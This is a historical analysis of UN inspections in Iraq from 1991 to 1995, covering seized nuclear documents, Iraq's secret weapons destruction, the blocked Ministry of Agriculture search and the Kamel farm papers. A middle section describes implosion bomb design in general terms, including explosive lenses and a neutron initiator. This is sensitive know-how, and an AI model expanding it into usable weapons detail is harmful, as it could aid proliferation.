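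The United States was also threatening force. On Tuesday it announced that it was sending two battalions of Patriot anti-missile systems to Saudi Arabia, with about 100 missiles and 1,300 soldiers. The *Los Angeles Times* noted that observers had expected this, so the standoff was not the only cause. Pentagon officials said the deployment would clear the way for more warplanes, and as many as 72 were waiting to join the 200 or so combat aircraft already in the region. Iraq (1991) complained to the UN of American aircraft in its airspace on 24 and 25 September. But Douglas Hurd, the British foreign secretary, said his government felt no urgency about returning to force.

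Soldiers could not have rescued the inspectors, who were surrounded by tall buildings in the middle of a capital city. Kay thought the threat worked anyway because Iraqi officials did not know what the Americans would do if the team came to harm. This is an inspector's reading of Iraqi motives, but it fits what Iraq did.

These influences are hard to separate, but comparing Tuesday with Monday helps. Iraq faced the same Security Council and much the same military threat on Monday, and papers still disappeared. The clearest difference on Tuesday was that the inspectors kept the documents with them. The comparison is only partial because outside pressure had less time to build on Monday. Still, pressure from New York and Washington probably did more to stop Iraq from seizing papers in the inspectors' cars than it could have done to make Iraq return papers from its own offices.

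### Iraq's objections and the relay to Washington

On the first day of the standoff, Iraq (1991) protested to the Security Council that the team had exceeded its mandate by photocopying the personal files of industrial and metallurgical staff. Anbari told reporters that the papers were only personnel records and had nothing to do with UN business. Hussein wrote in his letter that inspectors had searched employees' briefcases, handled their family photographs and medicines, opened private letters, photographed the number plates of staff cars and insisted on information about scientists' families. He called this a violation of human rights that put the scientists' lives in danger.

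Much of this is believable, since the team was searching offices in a hurry and could not know which drawer mattered. The worry about the scientists also had some basis, because the files would reach governments that had been bombing Iraq seven months earlier. But the inspectors had a good reason to want the files, which Ekeus said would show how complex the programme was and "how it hangs together". The May letters covered any record, with no exception for personnel files. A better agreement might have let inspectors use such files while limiting who else could see the names.

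The Council rejected Aziz's other charge, that Kay wanted the documents "for CIA purposes". Hussein asked why UNSCOM had put 27 Americans on a team of 44 when everyone knew that the United States was hostile to Iraq. The team needed some Americans because the IAEA had few people who knew anything about bomb design and the five recognised nuclear powers nominated the specialists, but this hardly explains why it needed 27.

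The charge gained some support after the standoff. According to Hussein's letter, Ekeus told journalists in New York on 30 September that Kay had given Washington important information about the documents before it reached the UN. Ekeus was reportedly unhappy about this and said that the team answered only to the IAEA and UNSCOM. He added that Washington now had more confidential information than the UN did, and that it was disturbing to see the Americans pass Kay's information to the press. The letter gives these remarks in Iraq's words, and Iraq had good reason to sharpen them. But outright invention would have been easy to expose, because Hussein was writing two days later about remarks made to journalists and asked for his letter to circulate as a Security Council document.

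Inspectors could share findings with intelligence services without breaking the rules. Kay said in 2000 that after some missions he went to an American and British facility in Bahrain and described what his team had found (Kay and Sutterlin). He said that Ekeus had told him to go. The inspectors depended on intelligence tips, which would improve only if the analysts learned which of their earlier tips had been wrong. Ekeus seems to have been upset in September because Washington received the information first and then publicised it.

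It is less clear whether the UN ordered the inspectors to stop. In his letter, Hussein reported that Ekeus was displeased but mentioned no order. Kay recalled receiving an order to stop after some mission later than June, and ignoring it. But that order concerned the daily reports he faxed to UNSCOM in New York as well as to Blix in Vienna, so it sounds like part of a quarrel between the two inspectorates.

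Sending the documents' contents out of Baghdad quickly was sensible because it protected the evidence even if Iraq seized the paper, but sharing them with one government before the UN was a mistake. It gave Iraq a legitimate complaint in addition to its weaker ones, and similar complaints did much more damage in the spying disputes of the late 1990s.

Hussein's most serious accusation was that inspectors with links to foreign intelligence had planted documents, particularly on 23 September. According to Davis and Kay, the team found the bomb-design reports that day.

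### What the papers showed about the bomb

The reports described an implosion weapon, in which ordinary explosives surround a core of uranium or plutonium and squeeze it enough to allow a runaway chain reaction. The blast must reach the core evenly from all sides, so designers use specially shaped charges called explosive lenses and detonators that fire almost simultaneously. A small device called an initiator releases a burst of neutrons at the right moment to start the reaction.

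Iraq's denial of any weapons work had been hard to disprove from equipment alone, because enriched uranium can also fuel a reactor. Thorne considers the most valuable find to be a progress report showing that PC-3 had been developing a polonium-beryllium initiator for an implosion weapon. Its scientists had also calculated how the materials in a simple implosion system would move under pressure, and had started work on the detonation and firing systems. None of this had a plausible connection with a reactor. Organisation charts and payrolls among the other papers showed that the programme was large and well funded.

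The next inspection team analysed the papers further. According to the IAEA's *Rapport sur la septième inspection effectuée en Iraq* (1991), PC-3's scientists had used programs to test several arrangements of the core and had adapted some of the programs to run on an IBM desktop computer. The scientists appeared to have tested two kinds of explosive lens between March and May 1990, probably in a bunker at Al Atheer. The tests seem to have produced only flat shock waves, but a bomb needs a spherical one that closes in on the core.

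The papers also undermined one of Iraq's cover stories. Iraq said it had developed a special type of detonator for the explosive bolts that separate the stages of a space rocket, but the IAEA had documents linking the detonator project to PC-3. Other documents showed that workers had produced, cast and machined uranium metal in two buildings at Tuwaitha. Documents and the inspectors' observations both indicated that Iraq had designed the Al Atheer plant to do such work on a large scale.

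Kay later said that the papers laid out "exactly in black and white" that Iraq was proceeding to produce a nuclear weapon. The IAEA's experts agreed that this was the aim, but concluded that the work was not very advanced. Iraq had done calculations and experiments for a basic weapon but did not yet have a workable design. Its electronics lagged behind its metallurgy and chemistry, and its home-made capacitors did not seem able to store enough energy to fire all the detonators. Iraq had tried to keep these files, which proved that the programme existed, but it was in Iraq's interest that they also helped to show the programme's limits.

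### The admission in October

The seventh inspection team, under Demetrius Perricos, arrived on 11 October. One of its tasks was to work out from the September papers what Iraq had achieved. It put its main questions in writing, because inspectors had learned that spoken questions did not produce explicit answers. On 14 October, Iraq acknowledged carrying out research and studies on making a nuclear weapon. A week later it admitted it had built Al Atheer partly for that purpose.

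The IAEA printed an Iraqi letter of admission with its report and wrote that the letter confirmed the validity of the documents found in September. Iraq had confirmed the work they described without confirming each page. But Hussein's suggestion of forgery, made less than two weeks earlier, was no longer credible, because a forger would have needed to know the details of a secret programme that Iraq was then still denying.

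Iraq's one remaining defence was that PC-3 was meant only to prepare the technical basis for a political decision on whether to build a bomb, and that nobody had made that decision. Engineers' progress reports could not settle this, because any such decision would more likely appear in the records of the country's leaders.

Once the inspectors had evidence of weapons work, Iraq gave them an organisation chart of PC-3, which had employed thousands of people. But its account of the weapon was superficial, and the IAEA noted that almost all of it could have come from published literature. When the eighth team followed up in November, Iraq gave vague answers, especially to questions based on the captured progress reports. In October, as in July, when it admitted to enrichment after inspectors photographed the equipment, Iraq conceded roughly what the inspectors could already prove.

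The September papers were much less helpful on foreign suppliers. Davis and Kay write that inspectors found procurement records in the second building and that analysts in Vienna were to use the papers to work out how Iraq had bought its equipment. In December, with the translation unfinished, the IAEA reported that the papers seemed to contain "only limited procurement data". It believed that Iraq had removed most such information and presumably destroyed it. Iraqi staff were also taking manufacturers' name tags off equipment. Between the October and November inspections, someone painted over markings on a machine that the inspectors had already examined.

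Removing name tags in Iraq could not hide a sale if the foreign seller was willing to describe it, because companies abroad still had their own records. One large European foundry gave the IAEA a drawing of six iron pieces it had made for the Iraqi State Electric Establishment. At about the same time, the foundry had received an order from a European company for 28 more, six of them to the same specifications. The inspectors concluded that at least 18 of the 28 were unfinished magnet cores or half-cores for the Tarmiya enrichment plant, and that the European company was an intermediary. The numbers they had seen in Iraq suggested that other foundries had supplied more.

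Most of PC-3's internal reports had no outside copy, and some were never found. In May 1997, Iraqi officials promised to look for two kinds that the IAEA still wanted, according to the IAEA's *Quatrième rapport unifié du Directeur général de l'Agence internationale de l'énergie atomique* (1997). These were reports on Iraqi-made furnaces for melting uranium and a study of whether Iraq could pass off Al Atheer as a materials research centre, the disguise that the high-level committee had been working on in April 1991. In July the officials said that they could not find them. They described the furnace plans from memory. For the study, they pointed to a brochure produced as part of the disguise and said it was an accurate summary, which the inspectors could not check without the study itself.

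## Weapons destroyed in secret in July 1991, without usable records

In the summer of 1991 Iraq secretly destroyed a large part of its missiles and its chemical and biological weapons, and kept few records of the destruction. It admitted this only in March 1992. UNSCOM then spent more than six years trying to verify Iraq's claims about what it had destroyed, largely from scrap metal and old aerial photographs.

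### The decision to destroy

Iraq first planned to keep the weapons. In the spring of 1991 the president's office collected reports on what the armed forces still had, and a high-level committee that included Tariq Aziz decided to declare only some of it, mostly the least modern weapons. This account comes from UNSCOM's last major report, which the Slovenian and Dutch ambassadors to the UN, Türk and van Walsum (1999), circulated in their *Letter dated 27 January 1999 from the Permanent Representatives of the Netherlands*. According to Butler, Iraq declared 48 operational missiles and 30 "special" warheads, which were built to carry chemical or biological agents. It held back another 85 missiles, 45 special warheads and all of its biological weapons.

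The photographs of the convoy at Fallujah upset this plan. According to the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, UNSCOM understood that the committee Iraq formed under Aziz two days later, on 30 June, ordered both the nuclear declaration and the secret destruction of other weapons. Iraq said it hid trucks carrying missile parts in the desert for a week in July before anyone decided to blow up the loads, so the committee may not have decided at once to destroy everything.

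Iraq could instead have handed the weapons over to UNSCOM inspectors, who were already supervising the destruction of the 48 declared missiles in early July. But surrendering another 85 would have meant admitting that the April declaration was false. Iraq probably saw secret destruction as a way to remove the risk of discovery without making that admission.

This would also explain why Iraq kept so few records. In a letter to the Security Council in November 1997, Iraq wrote that it had carried out the destruction "entirely unrecorded", because it was "not foreseen that Iraq needed to prove the destruction to anybody". That is hard to believe of a government that needed the Council's agreement to get sanctions lifted, unless it planned never to admit having had the weapons. In that case, any record of their destruction would have been evidence against it. In March 1992, after UNSCOM indicated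 that it had evidence of retained weapons, Iraq changed its story and said that it had destroyed them. It then needed such records to support its claim.

Iraq's 1997 claim that there were no records was also not quite true. In late 1995, after Hussein Kamel's defection, Iraq gave UNSCOM an inventory of the missiles it had destroyed and lists of destroyed components. Perhaps Iraq meant that nobody had documented the destruction itself. An inventory records what officials intended to destroy or reported destroying, so it is weaker evidence than a film of the explosion.

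Iraq continued the destruction after July, and after Resolution 707. It told UNSCOM in 1996 that three missiles had survived until October 1991, according to *UK Iraq strategy 1990 to 2000*, from the Iraq Inquiry, Britain's official inquiry into the 2003 war. Iraq also destroyed five mobile launchers that October, and said it was still melting down engine parts in November.

### Rebuilding the account from scrap

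UNSCOM first checked Iraq's account in 1992 and found the evidence broadly consistent with it. That April, Iraq showed inspectors the remains of what it said were 45 chemical warheads. The inspectors counted 43 nose cones, which seemed close enough to the declared number. Iraq later admitted planting about 25 of them. Only 20 of the destroyed warheads had been chemical. The other 25 were biological weapons that Iraq was not yet ready to disclose.

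After the revelations of August 1995, UNSCOM reinvestigated the secret destruction. It dug up the destruction sites, interviewed people who had taken part, asked foreign suppliers what they had sold, and compared Iraq's dates with aerial and satellite images from 1991. UNMOVIC reports that two states shared such images case by case, and that the images helped identify movements of weapons parts and undeclared destruction.

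These methods worked best for the missiles that Iraq had bought abroad, all of the Scud type. The supplier gave UNSCOM delivery figures and the serial numbers of engines and other components. With these, UNSCOM could draw up a material balance for all 819 missiles:

| What became of the missiles | Number | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Training and other use before 1980 | 8 | Iraqi documents |
| Firings in the Iran–Iraq war, 1980–1988 | 516 | Iraqi documents, with independent confirmation of some firings |
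| Tests and development, 1985–1990 | 69 | Iraqi documents, with independent confirmation of some tests |
| Firings in the Gulf War, 1991 | 93 | Iraqi documents, with independent confirmation of nearly all firings |
| Supervised destruction, July 1991 | 48 | Inspectors' own observation |
| Secret destruction, July and October 1991 | 85 | Iraqi documents and engine remains from 83 missiles |

In November 1997 UNSCOM's members said they were satisfied that 817 of the 819 missiles were "effectively accounted for". Iraq had evidently kept good records of how it used its missiles, including those it fired in the 1980s.

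UNSCOM had much less success accounting for what Iraq had made itself. The inventory of late 1995 also mentioned seven Iraqi-built missiles held by the army. Iraq said they were for training and that it had destroyed them with the others. Inspectors had recovered thousands of pieces of imported missiles but nothing from these seven, and Iraq then said that it had secretly removed them from the debris. The inventory had helped to settle the fate of 85 missiles, but it also raised a new question about these seven, which could have given officials a reason to hesitate before releasing another document.

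Inspectors had less success accounting for the engine parts. Iraq said it had blown some up in the desert and melted others in foundries. When inspectors dug up far fewer parts than Iraq had listed, Iraq said it had already dug up most of the missing ones in the spring of 1992 and melted them. Inspectors looked for the metal and found too little, and Iraq then said it had thrown the rest into rivers. In 1998 they recovered 300 to 400 kilograms from the rivers, out of a declared two tonnes.

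By then UNSCOM had given up counting components and was trying to match total weights. Iraq presented 91 ingots weighing 89 tonnes, more than the 77 tonnes it said it had melted. Only 24 of the ingots showed any sign of missile parts. The foundries had been melting other scrap at the same time. The ingots contained evidence of only three of the 35 imported turbopumps, which feed fuel into the engine.

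UNSCOM could at least use supplier records to catch errors in Iraq's account. Iraq said it had used up ten of the turbopumps in engine tests, but UNSCOM had documents proving that the pumps reached Iraq six months after the first of these supposed tests. Iraq also said that the manufacturer had used up one pump in a test and never delivered it, but documents showed that all 35 had arrived.

Interviews were less reliable because Iraq coached its witnesses. Iraq first said that several imported missile launchers had been lost in the Iran–Iraq war, then that it had destroyed them at Bismayah in July 1991. UNSCOM had Iraqi officials point out the spots, marked them with crosses visible from the air, and compared them with pictures taken at the time of the claimed destruction, which showed no sign of it. In August 1997, Iraq changed the date to October 1991, and UNSCOM identified the remains of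 all ten imported combat launchers, including the five that Iraq had destroyed under supervision. Iraq had apparently destroyed the launchers, but its witnesses had been giving a false date for years.

In September 1997 UNSCOM asked about the military purpose of the missile equipment, including launchers, that Iraq had kept for months after April 1991. With Butler in the room, Aziz ordered the Iraqi experts not to discuss it.

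### The fifteen warheads at Nibai

Iraq declared that 15 special warheads arrived at Nibai, in the desert north of Baghdad, at ten in the evening on 8 July 1991, and that it destroyed them there the next day. It produced a document to support this. UNSCOM then checked an aerial photograph of the site from 9 July, which showed no warheads and no destruction under way.

Butler's briefing does not give the hour of the photograph. If an aircraft or satellite took it in the morning, Iraq might still have blown up the warheads that afternoon. But the warheads should have been at the site since the previous night, unless someone had hidden them. At least part of Iraq's account was therefore probably wrong, and so was the document. It may have been an honest mistake, or someone may have written it later to fit the story. UNSCOM had reason to suspect that it was written later, because Iraq had admitted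 "recreating" import papers for its biological programme.

Other evidence contradicted Iraq's account of the warheads' movements. Iraq said that 15 biological warheads, apparently the same ones, left a hiding place by a Tigris canal on 7 July, but pictures showed that somebody had removed warheads from there about ten days earlier.

In August 1997 inspectors found pieces of special warheads at P3, another spot at Nibai, which Iraq had not declared as a destruction site for such warheads. Iraq said a farmer had dug up the pieces elsewhere, carried them a kilometre and reburied them two metres deep. In February 1998 it admitted that P3 was a separate destruction site. In March it declared that it had destroyed ten chemical warheads there, but UNSCOM found evidence of 15 special warheads, most probably biological.

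In January 1999, UNSCOM concluded that it had identified between 43 and 45 of the 45 special warheads from their fragments, and that Iraq's account of how it destroyed them was generally plausible. But after consulting outside experts, it decided that Iraq could not have destroyed the 15 biological warheads all at once, as declared, and must have kept some after July 1991. Laboratories also found breakdown products of nerve agents, in particular VX, on fragments from warheads that Iraq said had never held any chemical agent.

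UNSCOM could thus account for nearly all the declared special warheads while rejecting Iraq's account of their history. That history mattered to UNSCOM because a warhead is of little use without a missile. If Iraq had kept biological warheads after July, it might also have kept missiles to carry them, which would make its account of the missiles wrong too. The two sides agreed on some steps to clarify where the warheads had been hidden, but Iraq ended the effort on 30 July 1998, according to the Iraq Inquiry.

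### The villa and the trucks at Al Alam

Iraq hid some of the items it had set aside for destruction in July 1991. That month, Izzadin al-Majid, a major in the Special Republican Guard, received orders to take in a shipment of production equipment and key parts from the missile engine programme. He hid it at his villa in Abu Ghraib, west of Baghdad, until the Guard moved it elsewhere in March 1992. UNSCOM learned of this from Izzadin and others who took part, not from any Iraqi declaration.

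In October 1996, Iraq admitted to UNSCOM that it had hidden missile tools and components in July 1991, and said it had destroyed them in March 1992. It blamed Hussein Kamel for the deception. Iraq said the equipment had come from Al Alam, a dry riverbed near Tikrit, where it had sent ten truckloads of undamaged engine components. It said it had blown up nine of the loads and sent the tenth to the villa.

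UNSCOM's pictures of Al Alam from the first week of July showed more than 100 vehicles. The vehicles stayed until 18 July, and there was no sign of destruction until 22 July. Iraq denied any secret destruction on this scale and never explained the other 90 or so vehicles. When UNSCOM asked for vehicle logs and checkpoint records, Iraq said it had none.

That reply may have been true. UNSCOM's investigation found that convoys run by the Special Security Organization, the agency that protected the regime, could pass through checkpoints without papers. If that agency ran these convoys, as UNSCOM believed, there may never have been any logs. Iraq denied that the agency had played any part and admitted only a minor role for the Special Republican Guard.

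The Izzadin case is the stronger evidence of diversion, because UNSCOM had witnesses and Iraq conceded in July 1998 that it had misled UNSCOM for two years about the destruction of the engine components. The pictures of Al Alam show that Iraq's account was incomplete, but not what was in the trucks. They date from the week after Fallujah, when Iraq had other equipment to hide, including nuclear equipment. UNSCOM treated the unexplained vehicles as a sign that Iraq might have diverted much more missile equipment than it admitted, a reasonable but unproven suspicion.

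Butler acknowledged to the Security Council that some Iraqi accounts "have been proved to be correct", according to the text published by the Center for Nonproliferation Studies. He added that UNSCOM had verified some of the places where Iraq said it had hidden missile equipment. But UNSCOM could judge whether Iraq's statements were true only where it had some evidence of its own, and it had none for much of what Iraq had destroyed.

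### Why a true account could fail too

By 1998, whether Iraq could prove it had destroyed a weapon depended largely on how it had done so. A laboratory can identify the pieces of an exploded missile engine, but not a home-made shell casing that has been melted in a furnace. According to UNSCOM figures reproduced by the Center for Nonproliferation Studies, Iraq said it had destroyed 29,662 chemical and biological munitions on its own. UNSCOM accepted the destruction of about 13,660, which Iraq had blown up, but could not account for 15,900 empty ones that Iraq said it had melted.

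Even if Iraq had melted these munitions, they remained unaccounted for. More than 500 tonnes of missile propellant that Iraq said it had destroyed were also unaccounted for. The missing propellant was especially troubling because it was useful only in banned missiles, so any that survived would suggest that Iraq had kept missiles too. Iraq first told inspectors that the tanks at the destruction site were empty when it destroyed them, but later said that nearly half had been full. UNSCOM asked for the inventory of what Iraq had destroyed but never received it.

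The records were worst for the biological programme. Iraq said it had destroyed the weapons, the bulk agent and the related documents together in July 1991. It gave UNSCOM production records for only one year, and its figures for the other years were estimates. It produced a single page of a diary to show which agents had gone into which missile warheads. UNSCOM had another page that contradicted it, and Iraq said that somebody had recently destroyed the rest of the diary. UNSCOM concluded that it could not draw up a material balance for biological weapons because it had no firm figures for what Iraq had made or destroyed.

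Destroying the records also made it easier to keep equipment back. Once Iraq had said that it destroyed a large, uncounted quantity of equipment in the desert, it could explain any missing item as part of that quantity. UNSCOM believed Iraq had used partial destruction this way, to disguise what it diverted. A government that really had destroyed everything would have given the same explanation, and inspectors would have had no way to tell whether it was true.

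In August 1998 Iraq demanded that UNSCOM either show that Iraq still had banned items or declare that it had disarmed. The demand had some merit, since nobody can fully prove that something doesn't exist and the inspectors had been searching for seven years. UNSCOM replied, in the report that Türk and van Walsum circulated, that the Security Council had required Iraq to disclose its weapons and UNSCOM to verify what Iraq disclosed. It said that reversing these roles would carry a high risk of serious error because Iraq controlled the most important information. The reply was sound, but Iraq still had to produce evidence that, for some of the weapons, may no longer have existed.

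Inspectors watched Iraq destroy 48 missiles in early July 1991, which closed the matter without any such argument. UNSCOM took until November 1997 to reach a similar finding on the 85 missiles that Iraq destroyed in secret, even though it had the supplier's serial numbers for them.

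## The blocked search of the Ministry of Agriculture, July 1992

In July 1992 UNSCOM again tried to search an office building in central Baghdad for files, but this time Iraq kept the inspectors out for more than three weeks. They watched the building, the Ministry of Agriculture, from outside for 17 days and left after a man attacked them. A different team got in about six days later and found no weapons records.

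### The refusal

Major Karen Jansen of the US Army led a team to the ministry on Sunday 5 July. Iraqi officials barred the door and called the search "provocative and designed to humiliate the Iraqi government", according to The Christian Science Monitor's *UN Inspectors in Standoff at Iraq Ministry*. Jansen said UN headquarters had told her to keep watch while others tried to get permission to enter.

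In *Rolf Ekeus*, a UN oral history interview (Ekeus and Krasno, 1998), Ekeus recalled that UNSCOM's analysts had identified the building as a hiding place for weapons documents and expected to find missile parts there too. UNSCOM's *Chronology of Main Events* refers to "reliable information" that the site held archives, but does not name the weapons. Newspapers variously mentioned nuclear, chemical and biological files, but all of them mentioned missile files. A missile archive would have been very useful that summer, when UNSCOM had little but scrap metal to check Iraq's account of what it had secretly destroyed.

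Iraq argued that the ceasefire resolution did not cover civilian ministries, the *Monitor* reported. Tariq Aziz said Iraq would reject any demand that attacked its sovereignty, according to *The Independent*.

The UN Security Council answered the legal argument in a statement on 6 July. It recalled that Resolution 687 required Iraq to allow immediate inspection of any location UNSCOM chose, and that Iraq had accepted this as a condition of the ceasefire. It also quoted the clause of Resolution 707 that gave inspectors access to "any and all" areas and records. The Council demanded entry so that UNSCOM could establish "whether or not" the building held anything relevant. On this reading, inspectors could enter without first proving that files were inside.

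The Council had the better legal case. Neither the resolutions nor the May letters exempted civilian buildings, and Iraq could have hidden its files in any exempt building. Iraq's political complaint was stronger than its legal one. A ministry holds many papers that have nothing to do with weapons, and the original team included seven Americans and was led by a serving officer of an army that had fought Iraq the year before. Iraq also had grounds for suspicion because Kay's findings had been relayed to Washington the previous September. These concerns were a reason to limit who could read the ministry's papers, but they did not justify keeping every inspector out. Aziz effectively conceded this during the standoff when, The Independent reported, he offered to admit experts from "impartial" countries.

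The Council's statement demanded entry but did not order Iraq to leave the building's contents untouched in the meantime. An explicit order to do so would have removed the doubt about whether Resolution 707 protected documents. Iraq might have ignored the order, but any sign of removal would then have been clear evidence of a further breach.

### The threat that the Council left out

The Council called the refusal a "material and unacceptable breach" of Resolution 687. The Washington Institute, an American research organisation, notes that this wording was stronger than the "material breach" of earlier statements. But the Council did not threaten Iraq with any consequences in the statement.

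According to Ekeus and Krasno, Ekeus prepared the first draft with that month's Council president, a lawyer from Cape Verde. It warned that the refusal could have "serious consequences". In the closed meeting the American ambassador, Edward Perkins, asked the Council to take those words out, although Ekeus had expected the Americans to be the toughest members.

Ekeus then went to Baghdad to negotiate. Aziz told him that Iraq knew every word spoken in the Council's closed sessions, including the American request, and asked why Iraq should let the inspectors in. Ekeus left convinced that he could not win. Back in the United States, he told Brent Scowcroft, President Bush's national security adviser, what had happened. Scowcroft had not heard about the change and asked who had ordered it. An aide blushed and admitted giving the order. Ekeus thought the administration was tired after the parking-lot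 standoff and did not want another confrontation.

This account relies on Ekeus's memory alone, more than five years after the events, and he gets some dates wrong, placing part of the crisis in August. But the published statement contains no threat, which fits his account, and he had little reason to invent a story that embarrassed UNSCOM's most important supporter. If he is right, Iraq knew early in the standoff that it could refuse entry at little immediate risk.

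### Seventeen days outside

The inspectors parked at the front and back of the ministry to see what went in and out. Unlike the team in the car park ten months earlier, they held no documents, and all the documents they wanted were inside a building that Iraqi officials could use freely.

Inspectors kept watch day and night from parked cars in the summer heat. Ekeus called it a "terrible job" for professional scientists, and he had to rotate people out as morale sank. The Independent reported that thousands of demonstrators gathered to shout insults at the inspectors, and that Jansen and four others from her group of 16 left Baghdad during the protests, while twelve inspectors stayed. If those twelve worked in three shifts, only two people were watching each door at any time.

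The watch ended on or about 22 July. A man attacked the inspectors with a skewer and the Iraqi guards did not intervene, according to The Independent's *Iraqi attack leads to UN pull-back*. Ekeus, who remembered attacks with knives, ordered the team to leave. (That article counts 18 days outside the ministry, while most other reports count 17.)

It is not certain that the government organised the attack. The Los Angeles Times' *U.N.-Iraq Accord Ends Threat of Allied Strike* (1992) describes violence and intimidation "apparently with the government's approval". After the withdrawal, Saddam Hussein's press spokesman called the inspectors CIA spies and urged Iraqis to humiliate them, Cockburn and Castle reported in *Iraq defiant as America warns of war* (1992).

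Iraq could end the watch without organising anything. The inspectors depended on Iraqi guards for protection, so the guards only had to stand aside while somebody else made the street too dangerous. Ekeus could hardly have kept scientists there after the attack, and withdrawing them was the right decision even though it left the building unwatched.

### The agreement of 26 July

The Council did not threaten force on 6 July and did so only after the inspectors had left. Ekeus recalled that the Council took a couple of days to agree on the threat, and that the United States prepared to blow up the ministry. That would have punished Iraq, but it would also have destroyed any files still inside.

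Ekeus negotiated with Iraq's ambassador, Abdul Amir Anbari, in a New York hotel room to avoid the press, with Baghdad on the telephone. After four days of talks they announced an agreement on Sunday 26 July. The *Los Angeles Times* and an Associated Press report in the Oregon Daily Emerald's *Chief U.N. inspector hopes Iraqis serious* (1992) give the terms:

- Six inspectors would search the building: two Germans, a Swiss, a Finn, a Swede and a Russian. None came from a country that had sent combat forces to the Gulf War.
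- They would pick out documents and send them to a second site, where two Americans and a Russian would analyse them.
- They would not enter the minister's private office. Iraq had said that letting foreigners inspect it would be degrading and would violate its sovereignty.

Ekeus also agreed to come to Baghdad himself, which he later described as Iraq's only condition. He denied having let Iraq choose the team. That may be narrowly true, but the agreement gave Iraq much of what Aziz had proposed when he offered to admit "impartial" experts. The two-stage review was a sensible answer to the complaint about spying, because the Americans would see only papers that other inspectors had judged relevant. The exemption for the minister's office is harder to defend, because it gave Iraq a room where it could put anything it had not yet moved.

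Ekeus made these concessions even though he said at the time that he doubted much information remained in the building. In 1998 he said that he had not minded the delay by then, because inspectors were no longer watching the building and it was clear to him that Iraq had emptied it. He went ahead with the search "for the sake of it" and to avoid the bombing.

### What an empty building could show

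The new team finished its search on 29 July. Its German leader, Achim Biermann, reported finding no evidence directly related to weapons of mass destruction but said relevant material could have been removed, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *UN Inspectors Come Up Empty* (1992). Iraq's official press called the result a victory.

Several things could explain why the inspectors did not find the files. Iraq might have removed them during the roughly six days when nobody was watching the building. It might have smuggled them past the inspectors in the previous 17 days, or destroyed them inside. Officials might have moved them before 5 July, as they had tried to do in September 1991 after learning that Kay was coming. UNSCOM's information might also have been wrong, and the files might never have been there.

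An unbroken watch would have made the search result much more informative. Suppose that on 5 July the inspectors were 80 per cent sure the files were inside (the figures here are invented). Suppose also that Iraq had only a one in ten chance of getting the files past the watch or destroying them, and that a search would find any that remained. If the inspectors then found nothing, they should have lowered their estimate that the files had been there on 5 July to about 29 per cent. But if Iraq was certain to remove any files once the watch ended, the inspectors would have found nothing whether or not the files had been there, and their estimate should have stayed at 80 per cent.

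If Iraq was telling the truth, it also lost by blocking the search. A search immediately after an unbroken watch could have done much to clear the ministry of suspicion. Instead, UNSCOM could continue to believe that its information had been right.

Even the 17 days of watching gave limited protection to the few papers that might matter most. Ekeus said the team was making sure no "major items" went in or out. Two people at a door would notice a truck being loaded with missile parts or a whole archive, but they might well miss an official leaving with a few folders in a briefcase. They could do nothing about papers being shredded or burned inside.

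UNSCOM claimed to have some evidence of removal. Before the search, Ekeus told reporters that the inspectors would be able to tell whether anything had been removed since the watch ended, but he did not explain how. UNSCOM's chronology records that the evidence from the ministry was "consistent with the removal of items during the period the team was denied entry". This cautious claim does not identify the items, and the period includes both the days when the building was watched and the days when it was not.

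Ekeus went further in 1998, saying that the building was "cleaned out completely" and that there were "no documents of any sort", which he found funny in a ministry. If that was literally true, somebody must have cleared the building, because a working ministry produces paper every day. But Biermann's statement at the time was much narrower and would also fit a building full of farm records. Ekeus may have been exaggerating, or describing only the rooms that interested UNSCOM. Even a completely bare building would not prove that it had held weapons files, since officials who believed that the inspectors were spies had reason to remove ordinary papers too.

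Iraq probably removed something from the ministry. Its long refusal to allow a search is easier to understand if the building held papers worth protecting, although Iraq had also resisted searches on grounds of sovereignty. UNSCOM's claim that the papers were weapons archives depends almost entirely on the information it had before 5 July.

### Whether the compromise set a precedent

In the short run, the episode seems to have made the Council firmer. It kept the trade sanctions in place at its regular review on 27 July. The following January, Iraq refused to let UNSCOM use its own aircraft, and within days the Council warned of serious consequences. American, British and French aircraft then bombed sites in southern Iraq, and Iraq allowed the flights again. Ekeus said that after the ministry affair the Council never wavered, though it was "sometimes sagging maybe".

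The Council's firmness after July 1992 does not seem to have lasted. Looking back some years later in *A Chronology of Diminishing Response*, Saiontz found that the Council had not declared Iraq in material breach for obstructing inspectors since 1993, although Iraq had continued similar obstruction.

The agreement covered only one building and did not change the inspectors' legal rights. Perkins called it no guarantee for later inspections, according to *US Skeptical of Iraqi Cooperation, Perkins Says* (1992). But the agreement weakened a principle in UNSCOM's long-term monitoring plan, which the Council had approved the previous October. The plan required Iraq to "accept unconditionally" whichever inspectors UNSCOM chose. Iraq was still rejecting the plan in July 1992 and did not accept it until November 1993. The ministry agreement showed that Iraq could get an inspection team changed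 by holding out.

Iraq also kept arguing from sovereignty. In a joint statement with Iraq in April 1994, UNSCOM and the IAEA promised to use their rights in a way that respected its legitimate concerns about "sovereignty, independence, security and dignity". Special access rules for sensitive sites followed in 1996. Iraq had made such complaints since 1991, so the ministry agreement was probably not the only cause of either concession. But inspectors had by then accepted that a minister's office could be off limits. When Iraq agreed to renewed inspections in 2002, its letter again mentioned sovereignty and dignity. Trevan, UNSCOM's political adviser and spokesman from 1992 to 1995, read the words as code for "no inspections of palaces or government ministry buildings".

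## The documents at Hussein Kamel's chicken farm, August 1995

In August 1995 Iraq handed over weapons documents that were in a locked chicken house on a farm linked to Hussein Kamel, Saddam Hussein's son-in-law, who had fled to Jordan twelve days earlier. They contained at least seven times as many pages as the inspectors had taken out of the Baghdad car park in 1991. Iraq said Kamel had hidden them without the rest of the leadership knowing. UNSCOM did not believe this but could not prove its own account. Several kinds of document that it particularly wanted were missing from the boxes.

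### What UNSCOM believed in June

Two months earlier, UNSCOM had been close to declaring its work finished in two of its three fields, missiles and chemical weapons. On 20 June it told the Security Council, in a report circulated as the United Nations' *Note by the Secretary-General* (1995), that it had "a good overall picture" of both programmes and was confident that Iraq no longer had any significant banned capability in either field. UNSCOM accepted that it would never get a complete account, partly because Iraq had destroyed weapons and documents, but it did not think the remaining gaps looked like an effort to hide weapons.

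Some of this confidence came from physical checks. Iraq had recently shown UNSCOM where it had buried one of the three main ingredients of the nerve agent VX. Inspectors took samples, found the chemical in them, and judged that the pits were about the right size for the declared amount.

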